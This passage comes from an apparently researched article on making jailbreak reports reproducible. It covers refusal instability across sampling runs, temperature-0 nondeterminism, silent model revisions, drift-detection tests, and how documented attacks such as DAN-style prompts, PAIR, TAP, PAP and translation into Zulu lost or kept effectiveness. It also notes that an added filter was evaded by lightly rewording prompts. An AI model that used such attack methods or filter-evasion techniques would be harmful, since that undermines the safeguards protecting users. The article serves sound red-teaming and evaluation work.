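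| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 50% | 86% |

As in the earlier example with ten goals, the changes cancel out in the one-shot rate but not in the any-of-10 rate. If the model is more likely to refuse than comply on nearly every goal, as a well-defended model would be, the one-shot rate rises too. This may have happened with the attack that went from 2% to 20%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* hypothesizes something similar, that safeguards may work partly by making harmful answers unlikely rather than impossible.

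Reports of an any-of-k rate should therefore include the temperature. A one-shot rate sometimes doesn't need it, but readers can't tell when, and including it takes only one line.

### Refusals that change from run to run

An average over many goals also doesn't show how often chance decides whether a model refuses a particular request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this with 876 harmful prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails, with no jailbreak added. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers with caveats, and full answers.

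Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that fall into its most common category:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}.$$

One prompt got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so its index is 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. A prompt "flips" if its responses don't all fall into the same category.

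| Model | Prompts that flip over all 20 runs | At temperature 0 only | At temperature 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Llama's flip rate was highest at temperature 1, but it also gave the fewest full answers at that temperature, 3.0% of responses against 5.9% overall. Someone looking only at the one-shot rate would have called the model slightly safer at the higher temperature. Larsen suspects that some responses at temperature 1 were too incoherent to count as answers, which seems plausible because the experiment ran without the top-k and top-p limits that remove unlikely tokens.

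The figure of about a quarter of prompts should be discounted somewhat because it includes prompts that moved only between a refusal and a partial answer. If only a full answer counts as a failure, 11.4% of prompts flipped. The judge also added some noise. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two different judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

Many of the unstable prompts weren't especially dangerous, either. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 100 of the 112 copyright requests (89%) were unstable. The main Llama test had only about 125 unstable prompts, so if both counts come from that test, most of them were copyright requests. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. A jailbreak might well make a more dangerous request unstable too, but Larsen didn't test any jailbreaks or larger models.

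Larsen compared single responses with the majority verdict over all 20 responses and found that they agreed 92.4% of the time. When the majority was taken over only the five responses at the same temperature, agreement ranged from 97.7% at temperature 0 to 94.2% at temperature 1. Using three responses per prompt raised agreement with the 20-response majority to 95.0%. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more before decisions about deployment.

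However, the majority verdict is the wrong reference for a jailbreak report. If a model answers a harmful request 30% of the time and refuses otherwise, a majority vote over three responses will pass the request as safe 78% of the time. Larsen's count of the combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one full answer is more useful. There were 454 out of 3,504, or 13%, and in the median case an attacker would expect to need only two tries. Twenty runs would miss most prompts that a model answers one time in a hundred, so the 13% would probably grow with more attempts.

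### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

The flips at temperature 0 come from differences in the responses themselves. Across seeds, 73.4% of Llama's responses matched exactly, but only 17.6% of Qwen 2.5's did. The seeds can't have caused these differences, because nothing is drawn at random at temperature 0. The judge doesn't explain the flips either, since it changed its verdict in only 0.2% of cases where Llama's responses were identical.

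The best explanation of this is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines. It starts by explaining that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but canceling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. In the post, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different sums.

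The cores of a graphics chip may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this isn't the main cause of differences between identical runs, although engineers often blame it. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and a language model normally generates text without any operation that depends on which core finishes first.

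The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how its software divides up the additions. With a small batch, the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. A different chip or software version can also change the rounding.

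As a demonstration, the company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, though the company had not tried hard to optimise it. Someone testing an open model on their own machine can probably accept the delay, but a customer of a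 hosted model depends on the provider to adopt the fix.

Jailbreak verdicts vary much less than the response text. Qwen 2.5's wording usually changed at temperature 0, but its verdict flipped for only 9.2% of prompts. Over a whole test set, flips in opposite directions largely cancel. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that running some models on a hosted service changes attack success rate by no more than 1 to 3 percentage points. Flips therefore matter less for a benchmark than for a report about a single goal, where they can't cancel out.

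### Which settings a tester can still choose

The advice to test at temperature 0 is mostly out of date for the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none", and some models don't offer "none". Anthropic gives the same instruction for Claude Fable 5.2, where some values of these parameters produce an error.

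| Model | Can a tester set the temperature? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with effort "none" | medium |
| GPT-6 Luna | Only with effort "none" | medium |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", according to OpenAI, so their temperature is presumably fixed too. The fixed value isn't necessarily low. GPT-5 mini accepted only its default temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in the user forum thread *GPT-5 models*. By contrast, AWS's *Request and Response* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as optional settings for earlier Claude models, with top-p at 0.999 and top-k off by default.

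Support for seeds is also shrinking. Cohere still offers one, but users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has marked its seed parameter as deprecated in Chat Completions, its older interface. Microsoft promises only best-effort repeatability from the seed in its version of the service, and warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with one. The Feynman test suggests this is because each additional token is another chance for two almost equally likely tokens to swap rank.

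Losing these controls can help reproducibility in one way, because two testers who can't change the temperature can't choose different ones. The provider could still change the hidden value, though.

A log can contain settings that never took effect, as with the judge's temperature. OpenRouter silently ignores the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 too. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its main effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so the same request could run at the default effort on 21 June and at the requested effort a day later. In OpenAI's interface, a developer can change the effort partway through a conversation, but the response still reports the original level.

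### What to record when there is no control

A tester who can't control the randomness can still measure it by repeating the input and recording every verdict. "Three successes in ten attempts, temperature not settable, effort high" gives a checker a success rate and settings to compare with their own. Leaving the temperature blank is worse, because it could mean that the tester forgot to record it, left it at the default or couldn't set it.

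The raw request and response are better evidence than a list of intended settings. For Claude Fable 5.2, the response includes a reason for stopping and, if the safety classifiers refused the request, a category such as "bio". Someone checking the report can then tell a refusal by the classifiers from one the model wrote itself.

Reports should also record the limit on output length. Hidden reasoning counts towards this limit on both companies' reasoning models, so a response can end before any visible text appears. A keyword judge would count the empty response as a success because it contains no refusal, while a human reader would call it a failed attempt.

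Even with a perfect transcript, a jailbreak that takes several turns may not replay faithfully from another account. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning from earlier turns works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a checker replays the conversation from any other account, Anthropic's software removes that reasoning without returning an error. OpenAI likewise removes reasoning that comes from another organisation and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, does the same if the end user's identifier has changed. The model then receives the same visible words without its earlier reasoning, so a different result wouldn't show that the report was wrong. Both companies can list the removed reasoning in the response, although Anthropic does so only if the developer asks. A checker should look at that list before concluding anything from a failed replay.

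### System prompts and other instructions

Testers who write their own system prompt can attach its full text. If there was no system prompt, as in Larsen's experiment, the report should mention that too.

Hoang's chess test and the week of GPT-5.1 runs by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both suggest that small changes in instructions can alter a model's behaviour. This justifies recording the system prompt, but neither experiment measured jailbreaks, so they don't show how much the prompt would affect an attack success rate.

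For more autonomous work, OpenAI's GPT-6 guide offers developers a prompt that tells the model to leave out unsolicited warnings and disclaimers. Under Larsen's scoring, warnings help to make an answer count as a partial success instead of a full one. A system prompt with this line could therefore change the score from partial to full, even if the harmful information stayed the same.

The same line in a system prompt can also stop working on a newer model, so a checker who copies the prompt may not get the same effect. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above.

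Agents also read instructions from outside the system prompt. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to files such as AGENTS.md, where developers leave guidance for coding agents, and that conflicting guidance there may make it stop work early. If a reporter's project contained such a file and someone trying to reproduce the result starts from an empty folder, they are testing the model with different instructions.

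A reporter who suspects that the system prompt affected the result can run the input with and without it, but ten attempts each are usually too few to tell. If the true success rates are 30% and 10%, it takes about 60 attempts under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Reports from consumer apps

Someone who finds a jailbreak in a chatbot app usually can't report the temperature, seed or system prompt. The app adds its own system prompt and may add tools such as web search, notes from earlier conversations and extra filters. If an engineer sends the same message to the model through the developer interface, without these additions, the response may be more or less harmful than the original. The app's instructions might forbid the topic, or a web search might supply harmful details that the model wouldn't have produced alone.

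The provider can look up its own system prompt, so the reporter mainly needs to record the app and its version, the model selected, the exact time, and which tools and memory features were on. If the input still works in a new conversation with memory off, the failure doesn't depend on earlier messages or saved memories. If the input also works through the developer interface, the failure doesn't depend on the app.

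Reproducing a failure is harder when another company built the app, because the model's developer may not know that company's system prompt. The developer may still have the original request for a while, though. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, so a report made within that period that gives the exact time of the failure might in principle allow Anthropic to find what the app sent.

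## Whether a report can say which model was tested

Anthropic may be able to look up an old request, but anyone else checking a report has to send a new one and needs to know where to send it. To identify the model, most reporting forms collect only its name. That is often not enough, because providers reassign some names to new versions and can change nearly everything around a model without renaming it.

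### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot's name identifies one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but an alias may now point to a different snapshot than it did during the test. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three dates in 2026 when the alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, got a new snapshot: 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count ten releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months.

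The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Adding the test date doesn't always identify the snapshot either. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved an alias within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*, so a test during that week could have reached either the old snapshot or the new one.

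Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers. Five document a model name that stays tied to one snapshot, and two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Seven also run a chatbot, but none of the seven discloses which snapshot it uses.

### What the name leaves out

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model name, but it warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

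A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 can stop working, or start working, while the model stays the same, because its classifiers can change. They are meant to block whole categories of cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic said in mid-2026 that they might change in response to feedback and experience. The company can also adjust the classifiers' safety margin, a band of mostly harmless requests that they block as a precaution.

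Bugs have similar effects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that faults in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks. Such a jailbreak is a real flaw, but nobody can reproduce it once the company fixes the bug. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The models' names stayed the same, so a report about "GPT-6 Sol, September 2026" could refer to the model before or after the fix.

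Routing, the choice of which model or server handles a request, can send two attempts on the same day to different targets. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had infrastructure bugs in 2025, including routing errors, that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If the bugs hit requests independently, a tester who made ten attempts at the peak had a more than 80% chance that at least one was affected.

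Results also depend on how the model was accessed. Microsoft's Azure service by default adds content filters that OpenAI's own developer interface lacks, so a refusal on Azure is poor evidence that a jailbreak reported to OpenAI has stopped working. Hosts may also quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, but Groq doesn't disclose its format for the same model. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in ChatGPT through the system prompt, without changing the model's name. Some unofficial resellers may not provide the named model at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave outputs statistically different from those of the official service.

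Some providers return an identifier for the system behind the model. Apidog's *Fingerprint*, a copy of xAI's documentation, describes one that changes whenever any part of the backend changes. OpenAI introduced a similar field in the days of GPT-3.5. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user logged four requests to one model name and got two different values. The two values could have come from servers running slightly different software. A tester should save the identifier, but a new value doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed.

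The developers' own safety reports have the same problem. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its developer interface offers a snapshot dated 7 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing that connects those names to the snapshot. They also found that none of the nine developers publishes enough information for an outsider to verify that a response came from the system in a safety report. Anthropic came closest because it names the snapshot it evaluated, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions.

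Even a correctly named snapshot can behave differently later. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that behaviour changed under a fixed Claude name. In June the model had used its hidden reasoning in 59% of runs, but the configuration that later came closest to restoring the June behaviour used hidden reasoning in every run. One measure halved while a related one did not change, so a single average could have missed the difference.

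### When a snapshot retires

Providers eventually switch off old snapshots, and requests to them then fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. Safety concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

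Several results described earlier are affected:

| Snapshot | Earlier result | Shutdown on the developer's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI's tests of hijacked agents | 28 October 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SABER's forecasts of 1,000 attempts | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompt injection with up to 100 attempts | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Accuracy that moved with the date | 1 April 2027 |

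After a model is shut down, outsiders can't make new attempts and have only the saved outputs. If the invented report of three successes in ten attempts had been about a retired model, the plausible range for the success rate would permanently stay at 7% to 65%.

A model can sometimes still be run after its developer retires it. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it on its own service, and OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a retired model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this to the cost and complexity of keeping old models public, and repeats the company's commitment to preserve their weights. Anthropic's staff could therefore rerun the tests in an old report, though a faithful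 rerun would also need the filters and serving software of the time.

A report should also give the API version, because a request can stop working while its model still works. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so a checker who uses that version gets an error for a request that sets a temperature, even if the model once accepted that setting.

### Open weights and file hashes

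Retirement is a much smaller problem for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can keep a copy. A tester can also identify the copy exactly with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If even one weight differs, the hash will almost certainly differ.

The hash doesn't cover the software that runs the file. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026) switched a model from one serving program to another and detected the change from the model's outputs. The report should therefore name the program, its version, the numerical format and the hardware.

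When a company hosts an open model, the tester usually can't hash the weights file. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs statistically different from those of the weights Meta had released. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available, so a checker can ask for the same one, but the checker still has to rely on Replicate to report the hash correctly.

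### How to detect a silent revision

An outsider can send the same prompts on two dates and compare the answers. Because sampling makes answers vary even within one date, the outsider has to check whether they vary more between the dates. Gao and colleagues' test does this using only the text of the responses.

The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each prompt on each of the two dates, for a total of about 500 answers. Gao and colleagues used the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs as prompts and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.

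The next step is to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both have the same token, which is easier to read as a share of all positions. The tester averages it over pairs from the first date ($\bar{k}_{11}$), pairs from the second date ($\bar{k}_{22}$) and pairs with one answer from each ($\bar{k}_{12}$). The distance between the two dates is

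$$D = \bar{k}_{11} + \bar{k}_{22} - 2\bar{k}_{12}.$$

Suppose that, on each date, answers agree with one another at 30% of positions on average, but answers from different dates agree at 24%. Then $D = 0.30 + 0.30 - 0.48 = 0.12$. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be near zero.

To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the dates among the answers to each prompt and recalculates $D$, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01, and the tester concludes that something changed.

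With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically detected 77.4% of quantised or watermarked versions of a model. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three quarters of swaps between close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One round cost at most 93 cents.

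Someone who runs the test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system avoids this by accumulating evidence over successive tests. It sends 800 very short requests every few hours. In trials, it detected changes of model, version, serving program and quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

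Two cheaper methods need more access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compare the average values before and after a suspected change. Their later method, B3IT, looks for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for most likely at temperature 0. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

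The table compares the three methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it needs | Detection score | Hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text only | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Temperature at or near 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

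The B3IT figure comes from a later test with more models, where equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Many of the changes were also tiny, down to a single step of extra training, so the 0.67 understates how well equality testing would detect the replacement of a whole model.

The cheap methods rely on token probabilities or a choice of temperature, so they don't work on some of the newest commercial models. GPT-6 Astra provides neither, so its testers can only use methods that compare text.

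### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 hosted models every hour for up to several months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. Three of the changes were in the 37 models offered by OpenAI, xAI and Azure, over about 11 model-years of observation. The other 34 were in models from other hosts, which mostly serve open models, over about 32 model-years, or roughly one per model per year. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

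B3IT detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 inexpensive services within 23 days. One change had a public explanation. Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, so anyone who sent a reported jailbreak to the old name after that would have tested a different model. Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that a hardware failure had forced it to switch suppliers.

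None of OpenAI's 19 tracked models showed a change, which is some evidence that their weights stayed the same but much weaker evidence that their safeguards did. A filter that blocks requests about weapons is unlikely to react to the letter "x", so a company could replace the filter without changing the results of this test. To detect changes in safeguards, a tester has to include prompts that sometimes trigger them.

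*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5 made two months apart through the same alias. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is a better example of silent revision than an often-cited early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate versions, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so the differences aren't evidence of silent revision.

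### How many attempts show that a jailbreak has weakened

The most direct check is to repeat the jailbreak, but this takes more attempts than people tend to make. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one test the next, which the paper takes as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But if the model's code passes all its tests 80% of the time, a pass followed by a failure will happen 16% of the time with no change.

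Suppose a jailbreak's true success rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts on each date. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 60% to 30%, this is $7.84 \times 0.45 / 0.09$, or about 40.

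| Fall in success rate | Attempts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 40 |
| 30% to 15% | 120 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 |

With only ten attempts on each date, the chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 30% is about 30%. If the reporter made ten attempts, a checker who later made unlimited attempts would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting that fall, because the original rate would remain so uncertain. The reporter therefore has to make enough attempts while the original target still exists.

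A significant fall in the jailbreak's success rate also doesn't show what caused it. If answers to ordinary prompts changed at the same time, the weights, system prompt or serving software may have changed. If the jailbreak weakened but ordinary answers stayed the same, a new filter is more likely, but that is still a guess unless the provider confirms it.

### Who should identify the target

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log and disclose any change to a system prompt, classifier, router or set of tools within a fixed period. Larger shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation, and new dangerous capabilities or large changes in refusals would require a full re-evaluation. Replicate's hashes and Together AI's disclosure of its numerical formats show that parts of this proposal are already practical. But only two of the nine developers flag safety-relevant changes in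 their public change notes.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the compliance costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Changes to safeguards are particularly awkward to announce. Announcing a tighter filter may confirm that an earlier attack worked, and announcing a looser one tells attackers when to try again. A provider may also want to fix a newly reported jailbreak within hours, without first writing a public notice.

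These are good reasons not to describe a change in detail, but weaker reasons not to number it. A response could include separate version numbers for the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software. Attackers would learn that a filter had changed but not how, and they can often discover that anyway by retrying. A single number for the whole system would be less useful, because it would change with every minor server update.

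Testers can instead identify the target themselves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* recommends recording data collection dates and "behavioral anchors" as well as the model's name. For a jailbreak report, the anchors could be the model's answers to a fixed set of ordinary and borderline prompts, saved on the day of the test. Someone checking the report could then send the same prompts and compare the answers before drawing any conclusion from a refusal.

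Testers can fingerprint a model today for about a dollar, but fingerprints can be faked, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, and a provider that recognised the prompts could handle them differently. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage such tests. A tester who finds a difference still doesn't know which component changed, and only the provider can tell them.

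## How quickly documented attacks stop working

How much of a jailbreak report still applies after the target changes depends largely on whether it documented an exact prompt, a method or a class of weakness. A provider can block an exact prompt without fixing anything else. A method is a procedure, often automated, that writes new prompts for each target, so it may keep working after the provider has blocked every prompt it produced before. A class of weakness is broader still, because many methods can exploit it. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language.

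### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

OpenAI released dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 in March, June and November 2023, which let researchers try the same prompts on all three. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families of similar prompts and 129 from smaller families. The test questions covered 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy.

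| Snapshot | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) had success rates below 10%.

The first column helps to explain the fall. GPT-3.5 answered the plain questions as often as before, so it had not become more cautious in general. The November snapshot also refused the failed prompts when the researchers replaced the harmful question with a trivial sum. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself. By then, the average jailbreak did much worse than simply asking. (The 41% is so high because the questions include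 requests for legal advice and campaign emails, which the model usually answered. For fraud, the March figure was below 1%.)

The safeguard was easy to get around by lightly rewording the prompts. This raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of change, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to as much as 86%. On average, it took seven to ten rewordings to beat a prompt's old rate, so some of the recovery may come from picking versions that scored well by chance. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

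A single half-life doesn't fit these figures. If success rates decayed exponentially, the March and June averages would imply a half-life of nearly ten years, and the June and November averages one of 54 days. More likely, one update blocked most of the prompts during the 146 days between the last two snapshots. The older snapshots presumably stayed vulnerable, so the new safeguard would not have protected a customer who kept using the March one.

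### Old prompts and freshly written ones

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) compared old hand-written prompts with an automated method that writes new ones, using the same three snapshots and 390 of Shen and colleagues' questions. Takemoto tried each question with 24 of the hand-written prompts and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The automated method, which had up to 25 tries per question, stayed above 80% on all three snapshots.

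The gap was much wider for the more dangerous questions. On the November snapshot, the old prompts succeeded on 3 of 30 questions about illegal activity, and the new prompts on 18. Of the 30 questions about fraud, the old prompts succeeded on 2 and the new prompts on 20. The model answered none of these questions without a jailbreak.

Takemoto's rate fell from 66% to 51%, while Shen and colleagues' fell from 67% to 10%. Takemoto's is an any-of-24 rate, which stays high as long as one of the 24 prompts still works. The two studies must also have used different judging or settings. Takemoto sent each plain question to the November snapshot 25 times and got at least one answer for 34.4% of questions, which is below Shen and colleagues' average rate of 41.6%, even though extra attempts can't lower the rate under the same judge and settings. The trend within each study is still informative, but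 the rates can't be compared across the two.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attacks and covers three generations of a small Llama model. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised the comparison for its weak baseline. The table shows some of its success rates.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
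|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three popular hand-written prompts, average | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, which writes new prompts | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| All 17 attacks, average | 36% | 29% | 26% |

The hand-written prompts stopped working, while PAIR lost only seven points over two generations. Translation became more effective. Chu and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks on GPT-4 to its ability to read text that weaker models can't follow, which may also explain the increase here. A weakness can therefore grow as models improve, although even on Llama 3.1 the translated requests were less effective than the plain English ones.

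One result in the paper seems to contradict the GPT-3.5 history. A popular hand-written prompt succeeded on 99% of questions against GPT-3.5, apparently after OpenAI had blocked most such prompts. But the paper names the model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", with no date. The test may have used an older snapshot, or this prompt may have been one that OpenAI hadn't blocked.

### Decay or a bad rebuild

A checker who gets a low success rate from an old attack may also have rebuilt it badly. It is reassuring that *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks and got success rates averaging only 0.26 points above the published ones.

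The extra round of work on rebuilds that had fallen well short raised that average. Fang and colleagues report that the round improved the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Spread over all 30 attacks, that adds about 1.7 points, so the average deviation without it would have been roughly −1.5 points, which is still small.

Access to the original code mattered more. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the help of the published code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, the code made a difference of 49 percentage points. Someone who rebuilt that attack from its written description and saw it fail on a new model could easily conclude that the flaw had been fixed, when in fact the copy was poor.

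Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same goals and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Because the rebuilds roughly matched the published results on older models, most of the drop on GPT-5.1 is probably due to the model rather than to errors in the rebuilds, but some of it may come from attack settings that the original researchers chose for older models.

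An attack's age did not reliably predict whether it still worked. One from October 2024 succeeded on 78% of goals against GPT-5.1, while one from June 2025 succeeded on none. Revising prompts based on the target's responses did not always keep an attack working either. TAP, which does this, reached 86% on GPT-4o when rebuilt with its original settings, but 0% on GPT-5.1. Methods that use the target's responses averaged 26.8% on GPT-5.1, compared with 50.9% for methods that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best.

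### When a newer model is easier to break

Over longer periods, newer models usually resist attacks better. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a family. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but only because they couldn't follow a complicated prompt well enough to give a useful answer.

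Some methods also scored far below their originally published rates, at least partly because the judge in *JailMeter* accepts only a complete answer to the original request and rejects some responses that earlier judges would have accepted. *JailMeter* validated this judge on 330 responses, all from GPT-4o mini, so its accuracy on the other models is less certain.

A single new release can reverse the trend. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It used two attacks on all three models: TAP, and PAP, which rewrites a request once to make it persuasive, without seeing any response. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the response as harmful.

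| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
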